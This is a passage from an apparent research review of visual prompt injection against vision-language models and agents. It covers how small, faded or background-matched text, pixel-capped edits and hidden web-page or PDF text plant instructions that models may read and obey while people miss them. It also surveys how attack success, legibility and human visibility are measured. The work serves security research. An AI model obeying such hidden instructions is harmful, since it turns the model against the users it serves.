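| Model or viewer | 1024 × 768 image | 4096 × 3072 image | 8000 × 6000 image |
|---|---|---|---|
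| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 pixels | 6.5 pixels | 12.0 pixels |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 pixels | 8.1 pixels | 14.4 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high (same token limit as default) | 4.2 pixels | 7.5 pixels | 13.2 pixels |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 pixels | 4 to 6 pixels | rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 pixels | 9.0 pixels | 15.1 pixels |
| Person viewing the whole image, at best | 3.3 pixels | 9.4 pixels | 18.3 pixels |

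The thresholds on the small image fit the font-size results well. Capitals are usually about 0.7 times the font size, so they are about 4 pixels tall in 6-pixel type and nearly 6 in 8-pixel type. Attack success rises steeply between those two sizes, and over the same range these newer models go from missing most codes to reading most of them.

The limit for small, crisp letters has improved slightly. In Tang and Shin's eye-chart test, most current models needed roughly 5 pixels, compared with 7.2 for GPT-4o, 6.3 for GPT-5 and 6.0 for GPT-4.1. At 4 pixels, GPT-6 Astra read 27% of the characters and GPT-5 read 11%. There isn't much room left for improvement, because a capital E has three bars and two gaps and so takes five rows of pixels to draw cleanly.

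Larger images raise the threshold mainly because most services shrink them. GPT-6.1 Sol's default setting does not, so the model could still read letters of about 5 pixels in a 12-megapixel image, but the service rejected the largest image. On the 8000-pixel image, Gemini 3.8 Flash's threshold fell from 26.7 pixels at the lowest resolution setting to 10.8 at the highest. Shrinking doesn't explain the whole effect, because Qwen3.8-27B's threshold rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels on a 4096-pixel image that its hosting service left almost untouched.

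In an older test, *TIL* (Clavié and Brand, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash answered questions about A4 pages rendered at 72 to 300 pixels per inch and performed about the same at every resolution. At 72 pixels per inch, ordinary 11-point type is 11 pixels in size, with capitals about 8 pixels tall. If the pages used type of roughly that size, the letters were already above the limit at the lowest resolution, so a higher resolution would have helped little.

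### Small text in photographs

Photographed text has to be much larger than computer-generated text for models to read it accurately. In Tang and Shin's other test, 244 people filmed packaging, books and other objects, most of them while walking backwards, so that the same words went from clear to illegible. Models began to lose accuracy at a text height of around 20 pixels, four times the limit for computer-generated letters. The small text in these videos is also affected by motion blur, compression and awkward angles, so size explains only part of the lost accuracy. On frames with text of 20 pixels or less, GPT-6 Astra returned nothing 7.4% of the time.

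Training can lower this limit. After Tang and Shin trained two small Qwen models on such footage, the models' scores on text of 20 pixels or less rose by 14 and 10 points. The models could therefore recover some of the missing words, either from the image alone or by also guessing what a label was likely to say. Every model in these tests saw a cropped object, had one attempt and could not zoom, so an agent with more time could do better.

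### Reading small text and using it

Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, found that a model can need larger letters to answer questions from text than to transcribe it. Shi rendered passages containing the answers to 300 questions with characters about 6 pixels tall, then enlarged the images, which adds no information, to make the characters 9, 15 and 24 pixels tall. The model had to transcribe the passage in one test and answer a question from the image in another.

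On questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from ordinary text, its transcript of the image contained the answer 49% of the time at 9 pixels and 86% at 15 pixels, and barely improved at larger sizes. At 15 pixels, the model answered correctly 64% of the time from the image and 79% from its own transcript. Its accuracy from the image rose to 81% at 24 pixels. So the model had recognised the words but often failed to use them until it received them as text. Most of its wrong answers were other names from the same passage, not misspellings of the right one.

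The gap persisted in bigger models, but models that reason in writing before they answer had little or none, because they tend to copy out the relevant words first. GPT-6.1's gap was 3.6 points, and Gemini 4 had none. If obeying an instruction resembles answering a question, an older or faster model might be able to transcribe a small hidden instruction without being much influenced by it, while a model that reasons at length would be influenced more. This is a guess, because Shi tested only questions.

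Chen and colleagues did measure obedience at different sizes, with the harmful tool commands described earlier:

| Font size | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 7% | 5% | 76% |
| 12 pixels | 12% | 34% | 71% |
| 16 pixels | 24% | 43% | 82% |
| 24 pixels | 32% | 39% | 70% |
| Sized to fill one line | 47% | 47% | 85% |

Small type hindered attacks on two of the three models in this test, but Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 8-pixel text almost as often as large text. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 kept becoming more successful as the text grew well beyond the size at which current models can usually read clean type, so legibility probably wasn't what limited them at 16 or 24 pixels. Larger text may instead have had more influence on the model.

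### Cropping and magnifying

An agent can get around a service's resizing by cropping a region from the original image and submitting it separately. Vohra and Xu tested this with 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. They divided each photograph into up to nine overlapping tiles and sent these with an overview, which raised accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 51% to 84%, largely because the service had rejected 215 of the photographs as too large, while the tiles were within its size limit.

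They also let the models choose where to zoom. The model gave the edges of an area in one call, then received a full-resolution crop and an overview of the photograph in a second. This raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 68% to 83% and used about 40% as many image tokens as the tiles. Part of the benefit comes from enlargement alone, as in Shi's experiment. Claude had already received 304 of the photographs at full size, and tiles still improved accuracy on those by 12 points for Haiku and 5 for Sonnet.

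Models with a zoom tool don't always use it well. *ViRA* (2026) tested models with zoom tools on one-megapixel images. Several often answered without zooming, and in some cases models zoomed up to six times without covering the object in question. Newer models may need less magnification. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 could reliably find targets less than half the size that Gemini 3.8 needed, with the same number of image tokens. The targets were shapes, not letters, so the gain may not carry over fully to text.

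In all of these tests, the question was about the small detail, but nothing in a user's request points to a hidden line of text. Tiling would still enlarge that text, because it enlarges the whole image. A model that chooses its own crops would first have to detect something there, and these experiments did not test that.

A model's failure to mention small text is also weak evidence that an image contains none. When the codes in Vohra and Xu's test were far too small, the models read none correctly and generally responded that they could not read them. They did this less reliably on the photographs, where a plausible guess was always available. Among questions that a model got wrong from the whole photograph but right from tiles, the Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude.

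### When small text is clear to a model but not to a person

Crisp black text can be easy for a model and hard for a person only within a limited range of sizes. On an ordinary screen viewed from 60 centimetres, people need type of about 13 pixels to read fluently, while current models can read most 8-pixel type if the image is not shrunk first. Between those sizes, a person can still read the words slowly, but would probably skip them when looking for something else. Below about 6 pixels, both people and models struggle.

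The range is wider for large images, because software shrinks them to fit the screen. A letter 6 pixels tall in a 4096 × 3072 image shrinks to about 2 pixels when the whole image is in view, which is too small for anyone to read, but GPT-6.1 Sol receives it at its original size. The human limits in the table of thresholds are also optimistic, because they account only for the sharpness of the eye, and a letter at those limits is only about three screen pixels tall.

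The models' advantage disappears, and can reverse, when the person zooms in. At full size on the same screen, a letter 10 pixels tall covers 15 minutes of arc, three times the standard acuity limit. In an 8000 × 6000 image, the same letter is below the threshold of every model in the table unless the image is cropped first.

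## Text coloured to match its background in photographs

Someone can try to hide words in a photograph from people by making the letters nearly the same colour as the scene behind them, but a vision-language model then also has to separate the letters from the scene. Experiments since 2024 have generally found that fading the text makes it less effective, so the question is whether any text can be faint enough for people to miss but clear enough for a model to follow.

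### Early tests of faded words

In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) printed one wrong word on each photograph, such as "dog" on a picture of a cat, and asked models multiple-choice questions about the scene. They varied the word's size, colour, position and opacity. At 20% opacity, each pixel of a letter is one fifth text colour and four fifths photograph.

Without the word, LLaVA-v1.5 named the main object correctly 97.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 97.6% with the word at 20% opacity, 86.8% at 40%, 50.8% at 60% and 39.6% when the word was solid. The paper's discussion reports a 16.6-point drop at 20% opacity, but its detailed results show almost no drop at that level. Faint words lowered LLaVA's accuracy more on questions about colour, from about 90% on clean images to 69% at 20% opacity.

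Colour mattered less. LLaVA's accuracy on objects stayed between 38% and 59% across 23 fixed colours when the word was solid. Cheng and colleagues suggested that an attacker could pick a colour that blends into the background, but they did not test this.

Several of the same researchers later replaced the single word with a written instruction to give a particular answer, in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*. These are the attack success rates for four of the larger models:

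| Opacity of the text | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | LLaVA-v1.6-72B | Ovis2-16B | InternVL2.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 49% | 25% | 18% | 5% |
| 50% | 74% | 46% | 31% | 12% |
| 75% | 86% | 61% | 37% | 18% |
| 100% | 90% | 69% | 39% | 25% |

All four models followed faded text less often, but Qwen still followed it about half the time at 25% opacity. Text at that opacity isn't necessarily very faint. For example, white letters on a mid-grey surface would be 32 levels out of 255 brighter than their surroundings.

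### Instructions matched to the photograph

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, published in March 2026, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues matched the text colour to each photograph. They placed instructions in pictures from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes, and submitted the pictures to GPT-4-turbo, by then an old model. The text told the model to ignore the picture and output a fixed string, and an attack succeeded if the model did so. They sent each picture five times per setting, without a question or any other text, so the instruction had no user request to override. This made the attack easier than it would be in most real uses.

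When the text was bright purple, twelve different wordings succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. The researchers then took the average colour of the background and added a brightness offset, which is a fixed number of levels added to the red, green and blue values. They calculated the average in different ways:

| How the letters were coloured | Offset | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each letter matched to the patch behind it | +5 | 0% |
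| | +10 | 15% |
| | +20 | 19% |
| Same, with the text spread over several regions | 0 to +5 | 12–20% |
| | +15 to +25 | 15–25% |
| The photograph's own pixels brightened within each letter | varied | at most 10% |
| One colour for all letters, averaged over an even area | 0 | 18% |
| | +15 | 52% |
| | +20 | 64% |

With each way of averaging the background, text tended to succeed more often when it differed more from the photograph. Brightening the existing pixels worked worst, probably because the photograph's texture continues through the letters and breaks up their outlines. Darker letters also did poorly, with success rates of 5%, 9% and 11% at offsets of −5, −10 and −20.

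The 64% success rate depended a good deal on the instruction's wording. With the same colour, position and offset, two weaker versions succeeded only 35% and 41% of the time. GPT-4-turbo must have read the letters in most trials with the strongest version, so it probably also read many of the weaker ones without following them. Nagaraja and colleagues interpret low success rates as failures to detect the text, but they never asked the model to transcribe it, so they cannot tell whether it failed to read the instruction or read it and didn't follow it.

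Letter size also affected the results. Even bright purple text succeeded only 38% of the time at three tenths of the base font size, 10% at two tenths and never at one tenth. The software shrank text that did not fit the chosen area, so some of the faint instructions may have failed because they were small.

The results are also a poor guide to the offset at which a current model would stop responding. Newer models differed widely in the *Repeat-After-Me* tests, where Gemini 3.1 Pro usually followed text close to the page colour and two others never did.

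### Why an offset of 20 can look faint or obvious

In the example that *Image-based Prompt Injection* uses to explain its method, a dark patch of background has values of about 37, and adding 20 gives letters of about 57. Their relative luminances are 0.0185 and 0.0409, so W3C's contrast ratio is

(0.0409 + 0.05) / (0.0185 + 0.05) = 1.33

On a light grey wall with values of 200, the same offset gives letters of 220. The luminances are 0.578 and 0.716, which gives a contrast ratio of 1.22:1. Both contrast ratios are far below the accessibility minimum of 4.5:1.

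The two cases differ more than their ratios do. The dark letters emit 2.2 times as much light as their background, while the light ones emit only 1.24 times as much. The ratios are close because W3C's formula adds 0.05 to each luminance to allow for room light reflecting off the screen, which lowers the ratio most for dark shades. The dark letters could be much easier to see than the light ones on a good display in a dim room, but they might disappear on a phone in sunlight.

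Neither case is near the limit of human vision. People can detect the most visible gratings at a contrast below 1%, and the letters on the light wall are 24% brighter than their background. Large letters on that wall would therefore be easy to see, but 6-pixel letters on gravel might not be.

On a grey background, adding 20 to the green value alone changes the luminance about ten times as much as adding 20 to the blue value. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* that equal steps in RGB values can look unequal across hues. For faint grey text, they instead used ΔE, a colour distance designed to track how different two colours look.

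Four small open models were asked to read single words at different contrasts. Accuracy rose sharply over a narrow range of ΔE (colour difference), and where that range fell depended on the model and the font size. If GPT-4-turbo behaves similarly, its 19% success rate across many photographs could come from reading the text almost every time in some and almost never in others, depending on the background, rather than from a 19% chance in each.

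Text remains visible even at an offset of zero, because letters in a single average colour cover the grain and shadows of the surface behind them, leaving smooth shapes on a rough background. This probably explains why an instruction with no offset succeeded 18% of the time. The offset measures distance from an average colour, so it can considerably understate how much the letters differ from the pixels next to them.

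### A cap on how far each pixel can change

Another common approach is to limit how much any pixel may differ from the original. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is

max |x′ − x| ≤ ε

where the maximum is taken over every pixel and colour value. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (October 2025), Ruizhe Zhu tested instructions under caps of 8, 16 and 32 levels out of 255. The model was Llava-Next-72B, a large open model, and the images were 500 photographs of cats and dogs, resized to 672 × 672 pixels.

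Llava-Next had to choose the breed of the animal in each photograph from four options, and it was right 91% of the time on clean images. The hidden text was an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. Unlike GPT-4-turbo in the COCO test, Llava-Next had a real question to answer, so following the text meant abandoning the user's task. Zhu's program searched for the most evenly coloured places to put the text and changed every pixel of the letters by as much as the cap allowed.

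The table shows how often the model gave the chosen wrong answer. This would happen about 3% of the time by chance, since the model usually gets 9% of answers wrong and those errors would be spread over three wrong options. The last column gives the best result for adversarial noise, which Zhu computed using a smaller model or the vision encoder alone.

| Cap on pixel change | One copy of the text | Four or eight copies | Adversarial noise |
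|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 26.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |
| 16 levels | 48.6% | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| 32 levels | 69.4% | 76.6% | 12.6% |

Written text was far more effective than noise at every cap. Raising the cap from 8 to 16 levels nearly doubled the success rate for a single copy. Increasing the number of copies from four to eight made little difference, and Zhu suggests that too many copies may interfere with each other.

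The effect of text size depended on how faint the text was. At font size 10, a single copy succeeded only 8.4% of the time, even with a cap of 32 levels. With a cap of 8 levels, success peaked at size 30 and fell to 17.4% at size 50, because larger text had to extend into less even areas. With a cap of 32, size 50 did almost as well as size 30. Current models can read crisp black type at around 8 pixels, so the poor results at size 10 suggest that faint letters have to be larger. However, Llava-Next is an older model, and Zhu measured its answers, not its transcripts. Legge and Cheung found the same relationship between size and contrast in people.

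*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combined faint text with adversarial noise under a cap of 16 levels and tested commercial models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. The faint text alone had little influence on the reply unless the user asked about text in the image, which suggests that the models could read it but usually ignored it. Zhu's text succeeded 65% of the time under the same cap, but on a different model and in places chosen for their even colour, whereas Ding and colleagues always centred theirs.

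### Busy and plain backgrounds

Crowding and masking make letters on a busy background, such as a hedge, harder for people to identify, but Cai and colleagues' encoder tests suggested that texture also makes text harder for the model to read. Zhu therefore programmed software to look for even surfaces, as did Nagaraja and colleagues. Neither ran a matched test of the same text on plain and busy backgrounds, so their results don't show how much choosing even surfaces helped.

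In *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification*, a study of image-editing models, Sun, Rajan and colleagues (2026) directly compared plain and textured backgrounds, using logos instead of written instructions. They added a faint Mercedes-Benz logo to computer-generated pictures by changing its pixel values by just 2 levels, then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to add a car. The logo appeared in 45% of the edited pictures with plain backgrounds and 1% of those with textured backgrounds.

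*Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts* found that most of the models it tested could still transcribe faint instructions. They did best with near-black letters on solid black and near-white letters on solid white, where the contrast ratios are only about 1.03:1 and 1.04:1. Text at 25% opacity on photographs was harder for them to transcribe, even though white letters at that opacity on mid-grey would have a higher ratio of about 1.5:1. A plain background can therefore matter more than a modest increase in contrast.

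The text most likely to influence a model tends to be on sky, walls or pavement, where nothing hides the letters from people either. People who miss it there probably do so because a blank area gives them little reason to look, and people often overlook things they aren't searching for. Someone who did look, or who raised the picture's contrast, would be more likely to read text on a wall than text in a hedge.

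### Whether people would miss the text

The papers on hidden instructions describe their text as nearly invisible, imperceptible or hard to notice, but none reports showing the images to people and counting how many noticed it. *Image-based Prompt Injection* mentions mean squared error as a measure of distortion but gives no values. Zhu presents one picture with changes capped at 8 levels and judges the text hard to notice. Ding and colleagues define the attack so that any change within the cap counts as imperceptible.

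The cap comes from research on adversarial noise, where it is a more reasonable stand-in for visibility. Noise can raise one pixel's value and lower the next, a fine pattern that the eye largely blurs together, while text shifts every pixel of a stroke in the same direction. At Zhu's font size of 30, strokes are roughly 3 or 4 pixels wide. On an ordinary screen viewed from 60 centimetres, the strokes and gaps form a pattern of about 5 to 7 cycles per degree, close to the peak of human contrast sensitivity.

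A person looking straight at the text would probably see it in many of these pictures. On a plain mid-grey surface, letters 8 levels above their background are 14% brighter, and letters 16 levels above it are 29% brighter. Both differences are many times the contrast people need to detect a grating near the peak of their contrast sensitivity. Texture in a real photograph would hide some of the difference, but Zhu's program placed the text where there was least texture.

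Mean squared error has a different weakness, because it averages the squared change over the whole picture. If text covers 2% of an image and differs from the original by 20 levels, the error is 0.02 × 20², or 8. Brightening the entire image by 2.8 levels gives the same error, but nobody would notice that without a side-by-side comparison. *VisCode* (2020), a system for hiding data in pictures of charts, criticises a score based on this error for comparing pixels independently, and says that measures using a neural network's features better reflect human judgement. Those measures still only predict what people would see.

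These papers do not report the just noticeable difference, which *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) defines as the smallest change that human vision can perceive. Researchers would have to measure it with the same letters, backgrounds and viewing conditions as in the attack, and test separately whether people busy with another task notice the text.

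Even a good measure of how often people notice the text on average would not show how many pictures both fool the model and go unnoticed. Success rates and visibility vary from picture to picture, and the attacks may succeed mainly where the text is easiest to see. Very few pictures could then do both, even with a 64% success rate and text that most people miss in most pictures.

Sun and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of faint logos and patterns by showing the pictures to 30 volunteers before editing and recording which marks went unnoticed. At an offset of 5 levels, volunteers missed 70% to 88% of the marks, depending on the design. At 10 levels, they missed 30% to 67%. These figures cast doubt on the claim that an offset of 15 or 20 is nearly invisible, although a logo may be easier to spot than a line of small text.

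The researchers then looked only at pictures whose marks the volunteers had missed. At an offset of 5, Gemini drew the mark into its edited picture an average of 47 percentage points more often than when there was no hidden mark. This is good evidence that a model can respond to a faint shape that people overlook, but it doesn't establish that a model can do the same with a sentence. A logo only has to slightly change the look of an object the user has already requested, while an instruction has to remain legible letter by letter and the model then has to follow it. In the COCO photographs, instructions with letters matched to the patch behind them never succeeded at an offset of +5 when they stayed within one region. When they were spread over several regions, they succeeded at most 20% of the time at offsets of 0 to +5.

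## Reading an instruction is not the same as obeying it

The success rates for faint text in photographs combine two things: how often the model reads an instruction, and how often it acts on what it has read. If a model reads a share r of the instructions and obeys a share o of those it reads, the attack success rate is

s = r × o

Since o cannot be more than 1, r must be at least s. A success rate of 64% therefore means the model read at least part of the text in at least 64% of the images. But the success rate puts no upper limit on r. When s is 0, r could be anything from 0 to 1.

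Even the lower limit needs some care, because a few successes can happen by chance, as in Zhu's multiple-choice test. A model can also act on the gist of an instruction after misreading some of its words, so a success doesn't show that the whole line was legible.

### Two invented models with the same score

Suppose researchers show two hypothetical models 1,000 images containing faint instructions. Model A reads 90% of the instructions and obeys 10% of those it reads. Model B reads 10% but obeys 90% of those.

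| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions read | 900 | 100 |
| Instructions obeyed | 90 | 90 |
| Attack success rate | 9% | 9% |
| Success rate if every instruction were easy to read | 10% | 90% |
| Success rate if the model obeyed 90% of what it read | 81% | 9% |

The two models are equally risky in this test, but they support opposite conclusions about whether fading hides text. Model A could still read almost all of the faded text. Its low score comes from a tendency to ignore instructions in images, which a different wording or a software update could change even if the images stayed the same. Anyone who checks images for Model A therefore has to look for text at this contrast, even if people can hardly see it.

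With Model B, the instruction's faintness protects the user, because the same instruction in bold type would succeed nine times out of ten. The person checking should worry most about text that is easy to see but nobody has looked at, such as a line at the foot of a form.

### Copying, identifying and carrying out the same commands

Liu and colleagues measured reading and obedience separately. They took 191 English question-answering tasks, each with a source document such as a research paper, and planted a harmless command in each document. Six models received each document as text and as page images, with a warning that the source was untrusted. The researchers tested three commands: add a marker after the answer, put the marker and the answer together on one line, or replace the answer with a fixed phrase.

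Models usually obeyed a command less often when it was in an image than in text. GPT-5-nano added the marker for 78% of the text documents and none of the page images, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 94% to 47%. The effect also depended on the command. Qwen3-VL-8B rarely added the marker when it received page images, but it replaced its answer for 78% of them, compared with 99% of the text documents.

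To find out whether the models had read the commands they ignored, the researchers ran three tests on 90 of the documents. They asked the model to copy out the planted passage without obeying it. Separately, they asked it to pick the type of command from four options and give the exact marker or phrase involved. Finally, they asked the original question and checked whether the model carried out the command. These are the results for page images:

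| Model | Command | Copied out | Identified | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Add marker | 91% | 91% | 38% |
| | Reformat answer | 98% | 93% | 58% |
| | Replace answer | 96% | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | Add marker | 52% | 64% | 0% |
| | Reformat answer | 54% | 55% | 0% |
| | Replace answer | 37% | 86% | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Add marker | 67% | 7% | 0% |
| | Reformat answer | 72% | 24% | 2% |
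| | Replace answer | 76% | 49% | 77% |

Gemini could copy out and identify more than 90% of each kind of command, but it never replaced its answer. In another test, the user either allowed or forbade Gemini to follow the command on the page, without repeating it. When allowed, Gemini carried out the command 100% of the time, so it must have been able to read the text throughout.

A copying test can mislead too. When asked to copy out the command to replace its answer in the text documents, Qwen carried out the command in 89 of 90 cases. It scored 1% for copying, although it had received the command as ordinary characters and had plainly read it. GPT-5-nano showed a milder form of this problem with the same command in page images, copying out only 37% but identifying 86%. Each measure gives only a lower limit on how often a model read the command, so the highest is the best guide.

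Liu and colleagues also gave Qwen text extracted from the page images by optical character recognition, mistakes included. With this text, Qwen followed 42% of the commands to add a marker or reformat the answer, compared with 1% from the page images and 71% from the original text. Correcting the mistakes in the command made Qwen reproduce the marker more accurately but hardly changed how often it attempted to follow the command. Imperfect reading therefore cannot explain most of the difference between text and images.

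Legibility still mattered in some cases. Larger type and sharper pages each made Qwen replace its answer more often, by more than 25 percentage points. Presentation also mattered. Qwen almost never added the marker when the command was in the middle of a document, but it did so more than half the time when the command had its own page and referred to the user's question. A low rate for one wording in one position is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to another.

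### Why a model might ignore words it has read

Developers teach models to follow instructions mostly with text examples, while images usually appear in training as things to describe or answer questions about. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models therefore give less authority to commands in images. The ten models in the study transcribed between 97.2% and 100% of the words on plain black-on-white pages, excluding pages they declined to transcribe. On the same set of agent tasks, at least one of seven planted instructions worked in 0% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 nano made the most transcription errors and obeyed none of the instructions, whereas Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read almost every word and had the highest rate, 49%.

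The models could follow instructions in images. In a simpler test, each of six models followed a lone instruction nearly every time, whether it came as text or as an image. When a text instruction contradicted one in an image, the models followed the text instruction 2 to 300 times as often.

Training can change this preference. Zhang and colleagues trained three open models on harmless instructions presented as images, and attacks through images then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. They did not train comparison models on the same instructions as text, so some of the increase may have come from the models becoming more likely to follow instructions in general. *See the Text* (2025) also suggests that models do worse on ordinary tasks when the instructions are in an image because they lack such training.

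A model that ignores text in images avoids misleading instructions but can also miss legitimate ones. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, first checked that models could read text laid over a picture, and most detected it more than 80% of the time. They then had the models plan edits to pictures. Some of the pictures contained misleading instructions, and others contained legitimate notices, such as a copyright warning. GPT-5 read the text well in the first test, but in the second it followed none of the misleading instructions and only 3.7% of the legitimate notices. It seems to have disregarded the writing in general, so its perfect score against misleading text is not evidence that it could recognise an attack.

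Gemini 2.5 Pro followed misleading instructions 36% of the time when a separate step extracted the text from the image before the model made its plan, compared with 5.5% without that step. Products that run character recognition and pass the result to the model might therefore increase the influence of words in a picture, even if the model could already read them.

An older experiment reduced obedience without changing the images. In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4V abandoned the user's task and correctly completed the one written in the picture 15.8% of the time. When they told it to ignore instructions in images, the rate fell to 1.8%. Across five models, those that scored better on a separate reading test also tended to complete the task in the picture more often (correlation 0.86). But there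 were few models, and those that read better were also generally better at following instructions, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to reading.

### Refusals and failures to read

A model's reply sometimes shows why an attack failed. Balakrishnan and Mendapara sorted GPT-4o's replies to 50 visually degraded requests. With 6-pixel type, most of the failed attacks failed because the model had trouble reading the text. With the text rotated 90 degrees, all 50 attacks failed, but GPT-4o refused 28 of the requests and reported only 12 as unreadable.

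Poor legibility had obscured a difference in how the two models respond to harmful requests. When the 6-pixel text was made easier to read, GPT-4o mostly refused the requests it had previously failed to read. Mistral-Large-3 refused less often, so it complied more as its reading improved. On heavily blurred images, its misreadings fell from 20 to 5 and the success rate rose from 52% to 72%.

A refusal is good evidence that the model read enough to recognise the request as harmful, but a blank reply is harder to interpret. Claude returned nothing for 39 of the 50 heavily blurred images, which Balakrishnan and Mendapara attribute to a failure to process them. Blank replies fell to 14 when the text became easier to read, which supports their explanation.

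Sorting replies works less well for most visual prompt injections, where the user asks for something else. A model that reads the hidden instruction but ignores it may give the same answer as one that never saw it.

### What a sound test reports

A sound test measures whether a model can copy out the text when asked, whether it mentions the text unprompted and what it does in response, and compares the results with those for clearly visible text. Researchers should ask the model to copy out any writing in the image in a separate conversation from the attack. They should also try harmless words of the same size and colour, because a model may obey a command or decline to repeat it instead of copying it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gemini and GPT-5-nano both copied neutral passages accurately. Images without any text would show how often a model invents some. Asking for a transcript draws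 the model's attention to the writing, so the result may still overstate how much it reads during other tasks.

A spontaneous mention is when the model brings up the text even though the user asked about something else. It may be the only warning the user gets, but a model's silence is weak evidence that it missed the text. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested agents with planted content in readable text and found no visible reaction in 61.5% of GLM-5's attempts and 43.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

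Models can also be influenced by something they don't mention. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions it could answer correctly, but marked the images to endorse a wrong option. The model chose that option in 44 of 50 scenes, and in 40 of them its explanation left out the marks. When the researchers also added a misleading written hint, the model mentioned at least one of the cues much more often but chose the wrong option in 49 scenes, so mentioning a misleading cue doesn't necessarily mean the model has resisted it.

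Researchers should therefore record whether a model acted on an instruction separately from whether it mentioned it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a large attack competition in which 32 of the 41 scenarios counted a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed this in its final answer. That is a sensible measure of attacks that users would miss, but it counts an agent that obeyed and then admitted it as having withstood the attack. It also helps to separate attempts from completed actions, as *VPI-Bench* (2025) does for agents, because an agent that tries to obey and fails has still read something.

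The visible-text control uses the same instruction in the same place and at the same size, but in a colour that stands out. Dividing the faint-text success rate by the visible-text success rate estimates the share of faint instructions the model read. This assumes that the model reads nearly all the visible text and obeys faint and visible instructions equally often once it has read them. The estimate is 9/10, or 90%, for Model A and 9/90, or 10%, for Model B.

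In Balakrishnan and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o, 8-pixel type had a success rate of 3.5%, about 45% of the best rate at any size, which was 7.7%. The low rate at 8 pixels is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't read the type.

The estimate will be too low if a model can read faint text but is less influenced by it than by bold text. The ratio is 0 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 because they never obeyed the near-page-colour text in Chen and colleagues' tests, but only a transcription test could confirm that they read none of it. The ratio is not useful for a model that also ignores visible commands, as GPT-5-nano did with almost every page image.

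## Experiments with browser and computer-use agents

Agents that work on web pages or phones often receive a page as both pixels and text. Researchers need to establish which of the two contained an instruction before they draw conclusions about a model's vision.

### How text gets from a page to the model

Some agents work only from screenshots. According to *SnapGuard* (2026), at each step the model receives the user's request, a record of its earlier actions and a screenshot of the current page, then returns the next action, such as a click. Other agents read the page's code or its accessibility tree, a structured list of text, links and buttons that browsers build for screen-reading software. Many agents use both kinds of input.

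The pixel channel carries text only if the letters change some pixels and the change survives. White letters on a page of exactly the same white change no pixels, so no model could find them in a screenshot. The text channel still carries them unless the extraction software filters them out.

| Text on the page | Text channel | Pixel channel |
|---|---|---|
| Fully transparent, or exactly the page's colour | Arrives as ordinary characters | Absent |
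| Squeezed into a single pixel | Arrives as ordinary characters | At most one pixel changes, so there are no letters to read |
| Slightly different from the page's colour | Arrives as ordinary characters | Present if the difference survives compression and resizing |
| Drawn inside an image file | Absent, unless software adds a caption or runs character recognition | Present as drawn |

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, placed instructions in an accessibility tree, in the output of a software tool, and in a banner drawn on the screenshot. The first two made the model's text input longer, but the banner added almost nothing to it, so a filter that scans only the text input would miss the banner's instructions.

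### Instructions that people cannot see on the page

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test of the text channel with a fake council web page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions to AI assistants, one each in a code comment, a block that browsers don't display, white text on a white background, an image description, a one-pixel element and a visible note. The extraction software dropped the comment and the image description but passed on the other four instructions, three of which were invisible to a person. The page gave the price of a subscription as £52, but the model's copy also contained an instruction to tell the user that the subscription was free.

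Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, including through an agent that could run commands, write files and send email. Each time, the model answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. The test covered only one page on one person's home system. Saxton relies on a separate program, rather than the model's refusal, to prevent any agent that has read a web page from writing, sending or running anything for the rest of that run.

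Vision played no part in this test, so the result says nothing about whether the model could have read faint letters in a screenshot.

In Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, one assistant obeyed a hidden line of text on a page and three warned the user about it. The other eight may have ignored the line or never received it.

PDF files have the same two channels. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and OpenAI's Codex two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page. Both showed five problems and an optional challenge, but one version's text layer also contained a sixth problem and requests for the model to identify itself and produce a cryptographic signature. Howard asked for a complete answer sheet without mentioning any hidden text.

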